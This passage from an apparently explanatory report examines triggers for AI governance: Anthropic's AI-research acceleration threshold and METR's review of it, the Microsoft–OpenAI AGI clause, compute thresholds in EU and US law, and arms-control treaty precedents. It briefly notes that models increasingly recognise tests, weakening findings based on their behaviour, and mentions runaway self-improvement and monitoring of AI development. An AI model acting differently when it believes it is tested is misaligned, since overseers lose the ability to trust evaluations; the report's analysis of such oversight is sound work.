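which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year.

Researchers' work would have to speed up even more, because testing ideas also takes computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally. Algorithmic progress then depends on the square root of labour, so making it three times faster without more computing takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that researchers would need to speed up 4 to 9 times, and perhaps 10 times by now, because the easiest ideas are found first. On these assumptions, a company whose researchers had only doubled their output would be far below the threshold.

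In July 2026 Anthropic settled another doubtful case. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate because good ideas were running out, but AI tools kept it at the old rate. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because progress might only continue at the same pace. It wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admitted "has proven difficult to operationalize".

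Both clarifications are reasonable given that aim, and both use the reading that was harder to meet. Metaculus prefers to clarify its questions early, whereas Anthropic's July version took effect one week before the company next assessed its models against it.

### "Observe or expect"

That assessment appeared in August. In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but not by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

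METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But the reviewers thought the public report understated the acceleration, and found it plausible that the company had crossed its threshold by July 15. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

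On the same day, METR published a much larger study of Anthropic's progress, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The study took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR interviewed staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, hiring and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though its researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

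The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

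AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The report left out that this figure covers only well-specified tasks, where a program or a person can easily grade the result. Anthropic's threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole, and METR was unsure how far gains on well-specified tasks carry over to more open-ended work.

The threshold also uses a different baseline from METR's. Anthropic must compare its progress with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose a capability index normally rose by 10 points a year but once rose by 13 points a year over three generations. A current rate of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times the normal rate but about 1.5 times the fastest sustained rate. The difference could matter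 because Anthropic believed that causes other than AI had sped up its progress in 2025.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, read the public report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. By then Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks in a prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold.

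Anthropic based this ruling on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and expressly not on what it had observed from current models. One day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements can both be true because the policy has a clause that lets the company rule on an expectation, and the outcome depended on that clause.

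| What the threshold might have required | Answer in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers | No; Anthropic thought Mythos 5.2 was not close |
| An observed doubling in the speed of progress | Unclear; METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9, and Anthropic did not rely on one |
| An observed or expected doubling | Yes, by Anthropic's ruling |

There is good reason to count expectations, because a benchmark score reflects research that has already happened. A company that waits for a clear trend may find out about an acceleration months after it began. With an estimate of 1.9 and an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, Anthropic could have waited a long time for proof that the ratio was above two.

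But the policy doesn't specify how confident the company must be, or how soon it must expect the doubling. One executive might call a 60% chance within three years an expectation, while another might wait for a 90% chance within six months. If an indicator stood at 1.97 in July, outsiders could fairly ask why Anthropic didn't already expect it to reach 2. The company may have doubted that AI was the cause or that the trend would last. Nobody outside can show that it decided too late, because the policy sets no deadline for deciding.

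### What happens once the threshold is met

Reaching the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. The company plans ambitious security research, a system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for threats, and more thorough checks of its models' behaviour. It has promised to delay development only in certain circumstances. One is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Another is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

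The ruling may not fit the rest of the policy either. Anthropic must submit a heavily redacted risk report to a full outside review if the report covers a "highly capable" model, one that it concludes has crossed the threshold for AI research. In November, it ruled on its rate of progress and its future models rather than on an existing model. On a literal reading, the threshold has been met but no model has crossed it, so the review requirement might not apply yet. A reader who considered the requirement's purpose would say that it should. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

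### Evidence the public could not see

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published study. Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on it.

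The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are missing too. Outsiders therefore can't examine the forecasts Anthropic relied on for its ruling, though they can examine the benchmark trend, which it did not rely on. Zinner points out that the prospectus doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

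Sam McCandlish, the responsible scaling officer and one of the two people who make these rulings, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This argument is serious, because publishing the methods behind an acceleration might spread the danger that the threshold is meant to detect, but it doesn't rule out showing the evidence to more people in confidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the study at all. He suggested that Congress demand the full version.

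The public had to trust METR instead, and METR had reasons to be cautious about criticising Anthropic. It took no payment, but it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR's staff worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models.

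Anthropic had even more control over an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. The full outside review in Anthropic's policy has better terms, because reviewers see everything except what the company must legally withhold and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. But the company's leaders and the trust decide whether a report is redacted heavily enough to require this review.

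### The case for leaving room to judge

Companies have good reasons not to fix their thresholds too firmly. They wrote the early ones before anyone knew how to measure the capabilities in question, and Anthropic later decided that the capability described in its first trigger was not dangerous enough to warrant one. Exact tests also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) similarly report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure in public models. Models also increasingly show signs of recognising tests, which weakens findings based on their behaviour during testing. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that models may do this more often than it believes.

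A more exact rule would not have removed the uncertainty in November. METR had better access than any previous outsider, yet it could only narrow the acceleration to a factor of between about 1.3 and 3. The looser wording led to a warning, but a policy that required proof of a doubling would probably have led to no ruling at all.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that could never do this might lose business to a less careful rival without making anyone safer. But each company decides for itself whether its rivals have been reckless enough to justify an adjustment, and several companies could each cite the others as a reason to relax their requirements.

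Anthropic treated an uncertain result as a reason for caution with Opus 4, but nine months later it dropped a threshold that it was struggling to rule out. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a change is an honest correction or a convenient one, because the company explaining it also holds most of the evidence. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

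## Triggers in contracts and laws: the AGI clause and compute thresholds

A company can change a threshold it set for itself, as Anthropic did. A threshold in a contract or a law is harder to change, because the other party has to agree or a legislature has to act. For almost seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, and the two companies changed the test at least twice before dropping it. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have instead used the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is much easier to measure.

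### What counted as AGI

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and provided computing in return for access to its technology. OpenAI insisted that this access end once it achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) starts from OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (Techyes, 2026), the contract defines AGI in almost the same words but refers to a single "system".

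The contract's use of the singular could have mattered. Suppose OpenAI had one model that beat people at programming, another that beat them at accounting, and so on through most of the economy. Together the models would meet the charter's definition, but perhaps no single model would meet the contract's. Metaculus had the same problem when it required a "unified" system.

The rest of the definition is no easier to apply. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out that many jobs have no clear economic value, and that an AI might be able to do work that law or ethics prevents it from doing. Even a clairvoyant who could see every office in the world might therefore not know whether an AI had met the definition.

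OpenAI's board would decide whether the company had achieved AGI. The Information reports that this didn't trouble Microsoft's executives much in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. But Microsoft went on to invest about $13 billion and to build products such as Copilot on OpenAI's models. Declaring AGI would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's newest technology and let OpenAI license that technology to others, so OpenAI stood to gain from a decision that its own board would make.

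### The $100 billion test

The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement had added a financial condition for AGI. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* treats this condition as an addition to the charter's definition, so OpenAI would have had to meet both.

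The condition protected Microsoft from losing its access before its investment could pay off. OpenAI kept the clause but had little chance of using it soon, because it was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

The test required only the ability to generate the profits, which is harder to measure than the profits themselves. After earning $10 billion, OpenAI could have argued that its systems were clearly capable of earning the rest. Microsoft could have replied that no one could know this until the systems had earned it.

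Profit is also a poor proxy for general intelligence. A company might make $100 billion from advertisements in an ordinary chatbot. A company with a real AGI might earn little if several competitors had one too and drove prices down.

The amount may not have been fixed either. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes a $92 billion target in Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023. California Insider adds that the target was due to rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. Five 20% increases would raise it to about $229 billion (92 × 1.2⁵) before inflation. If the definition of AGI followed that target, AGI would have become harder to reach every year for reasons unrelated to AI.

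### A panel of experts, then a calendar

Microsoft (2025) announced in October that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The new agreement also reduced the consequences of such a declaration.

| What Microsoft had | When it would end |
|---|---|
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI |
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and exclusive sale of access to its models through Microsoft's cloud | At AGI |
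| Rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first |
| Rights to OpenAI's models and products | In 2032, with or without AGI |

According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft appeared to have won significant concessions. Its access to OpenAI's models no longer depended on whether AGI had been reached, and OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's other rights by declaring AGI on its own. OpenAI still had a strong reason to want a finding that AGI had been reached. Reuters puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at about 20%, so such a finding would have saved OpenAI about $2 billion a year for every $10 billion in annual sales.

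The panel would have been a more neutral judge than OpenAI's board, but it could only review a declaration that OpenAI chose to make. The announcement also named no members and gave no test for them to apply. Honest experts could have reached different verdicts because ideas of AGI vary so widely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that it hadn't changed the world much. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed such claims as "senseless benchmark hacking" and proposed 10% growth in the world economy as the real test.

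In February 2026, the companies said that the definition and the process had not changed. Two months later they signed new terms, which Microsoft (2026) published without mentioning AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Willison and The Decoder both conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

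Whether OpenAI owes Microsoft payments now depends on the date, so neither company has to convince anyone that AGI has or hasn't arrived. OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early, but it got the cap and can sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft lost its exclusivity, but its income is more predictable and it no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share.

Reuters cites a report that much of Amazon's investment in OpenAI could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI. If so, a judgment that OpenAI had achieved AGI would bring it new money, so it would again have an interest in the outcome.

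Reuters compares the Microsoft clause with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster strikes. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what the bond covered. Newer bonds often use a measurement as the trigger, such as the wind speed at a particular place. This sometimes gives the wrong answer, because a storm can destroy a town while the nearest gauge stays below the limit, but it rarely leads to years in court. Buyers of drug companies similarly tie later payments to whether the US regulator approves a drug by a certain date. No regulator certifies AGI, so lawmakers who wanted a clear trigger for AI looked for a quantity they could measure.

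### Laws that count operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model. Developers have generally made models more capable by making them larger and training them on more data, both of which take more operations. Four American and European measures use this total as a proxy for capability.

| Measure | Threshold | Main duties | Who can change the number |
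|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents; developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework | The legislature, with yearly advice from the state's Department of Technology |
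| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Large developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | The legislature |
| US executive order of 2023 | Over 10²⁶, or over 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government | The Secretary of Commerce |

President Biden issued the executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order set a lower threshold for biological models because the number of operations needed for a dangerous capability depends on the subject. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

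The laws also differ in how they allow for errors in the proxy. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is only presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that is just as capable. California's law has no such correction, so a model below 10²⁶ operations is not a "frontier model" even if it is as capable as models above the threshold.

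### Estimating a model's training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good first estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

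Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, the model that did well in the 2025 Turing test study, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is almost four times the EU threshold but less than 40% of California's. A model of the same size would need about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶.

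The formula is less reliable for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, because the estimate must then use the number of active parameters, which companies often keep secret. The formula also leaves out some of the computation needed to process long texts.

A larger omission is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes another six. If Meta's model wrote 10 trillion tokens of attempted solutions and learned from half of them, that would add about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than half of the original total. The basic formula would count none of these. It also leaves out the work of a larger model that writes training material for a smaller one.

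### What counts as training

Whether a law applies to a model depends partly on which of these operations count toward the law's compute threshold. The EU AI Act's introductory text and the Commission's 2025 guidelines largely define which ones count in Europe, and SB 53 has its own rule.

| Added compute | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts if it comes before release | Counts, together with the original training |
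| Generating artificial training data | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Fine-tuning by another company | That company takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original compute | That company takes on duties only if it uses over 10²⁶ operations itself |
| Letting the finished model think for longer | Does not count | Does not count |

New York amended its act to align with California's, so the same reading probably applies there. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models trained on a frontier model's outputs, a technique called distillation, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. The 2023 executive order referred only to the computing power used to train a model and did not specify how to treat later fine-tuning.

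These rules close the most obvious loophole. A developer can't train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, add 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning and treat the two stages as separate models that each fall below California's threshold. But the rules give less protection against another company that adds a dangerous skill with little compute. Under the EU's one-third rule, a company could use up to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations to modify Meta's model without taking on a developer's duties, and teaching a model a narrow skill usually takes far less than that.

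Neither law counts the compute used to run a model, although a higher effort setting can greatly raise a model's score, as it did for Claude Opus 5.5.

### Frontier models below the frontier threshold

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer gave the best public evidence so far on how well a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations identifies leading models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably fewer. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reported the 10²⁶ figure.

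*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic that the totals include reinforcement learning and other later training, so counting fine-tuning would not raise them. On those numbers, California's law would not classify most of the year's Claude models as frontier models.

How the computing is counted could still change the answer for some of them. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI probably make some new models by continuing to train older ones. Under California's rule, the older model's operations would then count toward the new one's total. In Europe, the total must also include the computing used to generate artificial training data.

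The law may still apply to a developer whose model falls below the threshold. Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, but Nesov guesses that the strongest, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10²⁶ operations. Training even one such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer in California, and its revenue is large enough that it would have to publish a safety framework. It would not have to publish a report with each model that stays below the threshold. A model just under 10²⁶ is also still well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

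Nesov also doubts that the disclosure makes compute thresholds useless, because the most dangerous capabilities may take more compute than most Claude models did. He supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods have since cut the requirement by a factor of three. A developer would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it, which is California's threshold. These figures are guesses, and even a small further gain in efficiency would put a model as good as Fable 5.0 below the threshold.

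Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Nesov had estimated about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for some of the Opus 4 models, and after the disclosure he considered a quarter of that. Anthropic knows how many operations it used, but a skilled outsider's estimate can apparently be wrong by enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

### How fast a fixed threshold drifts

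Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one scale so that they could compare models that had never taken the same tests. They put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, the number needed after t years is

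10²⁶ / 6ᵗ

The requirement falls to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. It falls tenfold every log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about fifteen months. A capability that took 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the executive order in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in December 2026, a reduction by a factor of about 260 that puts it far below even the EU threshold.

The result depends heavily on the rate.

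| Efficiency gain per year | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold | Operations needed after three years, starting from 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 53 months | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | 25 months | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 15 months | 4.6 × 10²³ |

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives the slowest rate. It found that the training compute needed to match a 2012 image recognition system fell 44-fold by 2019, with efficiency doubling every 16 months. Anthropic's policy uses the middle rate as an example of a normal year.

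The sixfold efficiency estimate may already be too low. OpenAI recently published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly each one predicts text after the first stage of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This doesn't mean efficiency is improving seven times faster, because a company can also lower its loss by using more compute. OpenAI also measured the loss only on text from its own codebase. Still, an efficiency estimate from 2025 could easily be out of date.

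Whether the threshold becomes too loose or too strict depends on what lawmakers want it to find. If they are worried about a fixed danger, such as a model that can help an amateur make a virus, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, or more and more dangerous models will fall below it. If they want to identify the most advanced models, they may have to raise it, because developers with larger computers will train many models that exceed the old threshold but are far from the frontier. The EU AI Act mixes the two aims, since it addresses serious risks but defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models.

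The legal procedures for changing thresholds are slow compared with improvements in efficiency. After the Commission proposes and adopts a change to its threshold, the Parliament and the governments have three months to object, which they can extend to six. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it improves by a factor of 1.57 in three months and almost 2.5 in six, and the Commission also needs time to propose the change. California's department gives its advice once a year, and the state legislature then has to pass a new law.

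### Why lawmakers still use compute

A developer can estimate training compute before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips and budget for the electricity. For example, an Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common number format. If 50,000 of them run at 40% of that speed for 60 days, they perform

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 10²⁶ operations

A regulator who sees the company's records can compare this figure with the estimate from parameters and tokens. The two methods won't agree exactly, but an error of 30% matters only for models close to the threshold. By contrast, nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists. The dispute over AGI would also have remained even if Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on every measurement.

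This early warning is useful even if compute is a mediocre proxy. A law triggered only by a dangerous test result could leave a developer no time to improve its security before it had a model worth stealing. Unlike a benchmark score, compute can't become saturated, and there are no test answers to leak. A developer could try to stay just below the threshold, but it would have to train with less compute or find more efficient methods.

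A compute threshold is easiest to defend as a first filter that selects models for closer testing. The EU AI Act comes closest to this, because the Commission can correct mistakes in both directions. But its power to designate models below the threshold will help only if someone notices them, and their developers have no duty to notify the Commission. California treats compute more as the final criterion, at least for deciding which models need a report.

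Replacing compute with a measure of the trained model would solve some of these problems and create others. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use loss to set common limits on how fast they advance. Loss would capture efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models much of what makes them useful. The companies would also have to agree on which text to measure loss on.

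SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria but, as Kaplan's disclosure showed, much less well on outside verification. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, four weeks after Kaplan published his disclosure.

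## Triggers in treaties: the arms-control record and proposals for AI

A bad definition or compute threshold is harder to fix in a treaty than in a law, which a legislature can replace. Changing a treaty requires the consent of other governments, some of them rivals, and often no court can settle what its words mean. The relevant technology or science changed after governments signed treaties on missile defence, chemical weapons and the ozone layer. Each treaty handled the change differently, though three cases are too few to estimate a failure rate.

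### "Other physical principles"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's long-range missiles. These defences then consisted of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, and the treaty let each country keep a limited number of them at fixed sites on land. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying systems that were mobile or based at sea, in the air or in space.

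The negotiators knew that another technology, such as a laser, might one day take the place of interceptors. They addressed this in a side text, Agreed Statement D, which The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts* reproduces. Under the statement, if anyone created systems "based on other physical principles", then "specific limitations on such systems and their components would be subject to discussion".

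In 1983 President Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that included lasers in space, and his officials had to decide whether the treaty allowed testing them. Much depended on the word "currently" in Article II, which describes a missile defence as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. On the narrow reading, those three are only examples from 1972, so Article V also bans testing a laser in space. On the broad reading, they define the term, so only Statement D covers lasers. Supporters of the broad reading asked why the negotiators would have written Statement D if Article V already covered new technology. Their opponents had a good answer: Article V does not ban fixed systems on land, so Statement D was needed to cover lasers there.

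Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced the broad reading in a television interview on October 6, 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* reports that the Soviets said the American programme would violate the treaty, many European allies objected, and Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, complained that the new reading would gut it. Later that month Secretary of State George Shultz promised to keep to the narrow reading in practice, while insisting that the broad one was justified. The promise required little change at first, because the planned tests already fitted the narrow reading, as an internal document published by the State Department's Office of the Historian also points out.

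Nobody had the authority to choose between the readings. The two countries could raise complaints in a Standing Consultative Commission, but it could not impose sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017). Each country watched the other by satellite, which worked for large objects. American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, which violated the treaty's requirement that new early-warning radars stand on the border and face outwards. The Soviet Union did not admit the violation until 1989. Satellites could not help with the argument over lasers, because the two governments disagreed about what a word meant.

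In the end, Congress did most to hold the United States to the narrow reading. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, defended the broad reading in a study for Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* notes that both governments had by then followed the narrow one for 15 years. Senator Sam Nunn supported the narrow reading because of what officials had told the Senate before it approved the treaty, and Congress refused to fund tests that this reading prohibited. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that the broad reading was legally correct and would also make research faster and cheaper. Speed and cost are reasons to renegotiate a treaty, but they don't show what the two countries had agreed.

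A later dispute was over when a defence against shorter-range missiles, which the treaty allowed, became good enough to stop long-range ones. In 1997 the United States, Russia and three other former Soviet republics settled it by agreeing that target missiles in tests could not exceed a speed of 5 kilometres a second or a range of 3,500 kilometres, according to the text published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. A missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres reaches about 7 kilometres a second, well above the limit. But the agreement limited the test targets rather than the capability of the defence, and a system that reliably hits targets at 5 kilometres a second might also hit faster ones it has never been tested against.

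The talks took nearly four years. The United States never ratified the result, and it left the whole treaty in 2002.

### A nerve agent missing from the list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a general ban with lists. The general ban covers any toxic chemical unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The lists name the chemicals that members must declare and let inspectors check. The strictest list, Schedule 1, contains chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or ingredients for them.

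On March 4, 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was A-234, one of the Novichok nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. None of these agents was on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals at the time. The attack still violated the convention, because poisoning people is not a purpose it permits. But a government that made a small amount of A-234 had no duty to declare it under Schedule 1, so there was what this report calls a missed trigger for inspections, though not for the ban itself.

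A ban defined by purpose covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet, but the purpose is hard to prove before someone uses the weapon. A list gives inspectors specific substances to look for, but it covers only those that governments have already agreed to add.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, confirmed which chemical the attackers had used but did not rule on who was responsible. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

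The same governments then had to agree on new entries for the list. Members can change the list without ratifying an amendment, but if any member objects within 90 days, the proposed change goes to the full conference. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia first objected to a proposal from Canada, the Netherlands and the United States, then changed its position once the others accepted a Russian proposal to add further chemicals. The conference approved both proposals by consensus on November 27, 2019. The new entries cover whole families of related molecules as well as single substances, so a chemist can't avoid the controls by altering one small part of a molecule.

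OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives June 7, 2020 as the date the changes took effect, 27 months after the attack. The full delay was much longer, because the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov had publicly revealed the Novichok programme in 1992. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes the agreement, which came only after a public poisoning, as an important act of cooperation at a time when members were accusing one another of violations.

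### Tightening the rules by vote

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members expected the science to improve, so they wrote a procedure for tightening the limits. Under Article 2, expert assessments come first. The members then receive any proposed change, called an adjustment, at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. They must try to reach a consensus, but if they can't, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change.

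An adjustment binds every member, including those who voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. It normally takes effect six months after the official notice. The original rule also required the majority to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals. An amendment agreed in London in 1990, and published on the website of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), instead requires a majority among developing countries and another among the rest, so neither group can outvote the other.

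The shortcut applies only to chemicals that the protocol already controls. To add a new one, members need an ordinary amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members used both procedures at their September 1997 meeting in Montreal.

Members report their own production and consumption. A committee of ten members examines cases of apparent non-compliance, and the full meeting decides on a response, such as help, a warning or the loss of some treaty rights. This is much closer to a resolver than anything in the missile treaty.

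According to a United Nations notice, members of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* adopted several adjustments to it on December 7, 1995, and most took effect on August 5, 1996. Counting the six months' warning before the meeting, the process took about 14 months.

### Treaty time and AI time

The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. If the parties to a treaty that relied on the index had begun a Montreal-style adjustment when the test came out, the new limit might still not have taken effect by the end of that period.

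A compute threshold would also become outdated. The table shows how much more efficient AI training would become during each of the three revisions, at two of the rates discussed in the previous section.

| Revision | Time taken | Gain at 3 times a year | Gain at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustments, from proposal to legal force | 14 months | 3.6-fold | 8-fold |
| Novichok listing, from attack to legal force | 27 months | 12-fold | 56-fold |
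| Missile test limits, from first talks to agreed text | 45 months | 62-fold | 830-fold |

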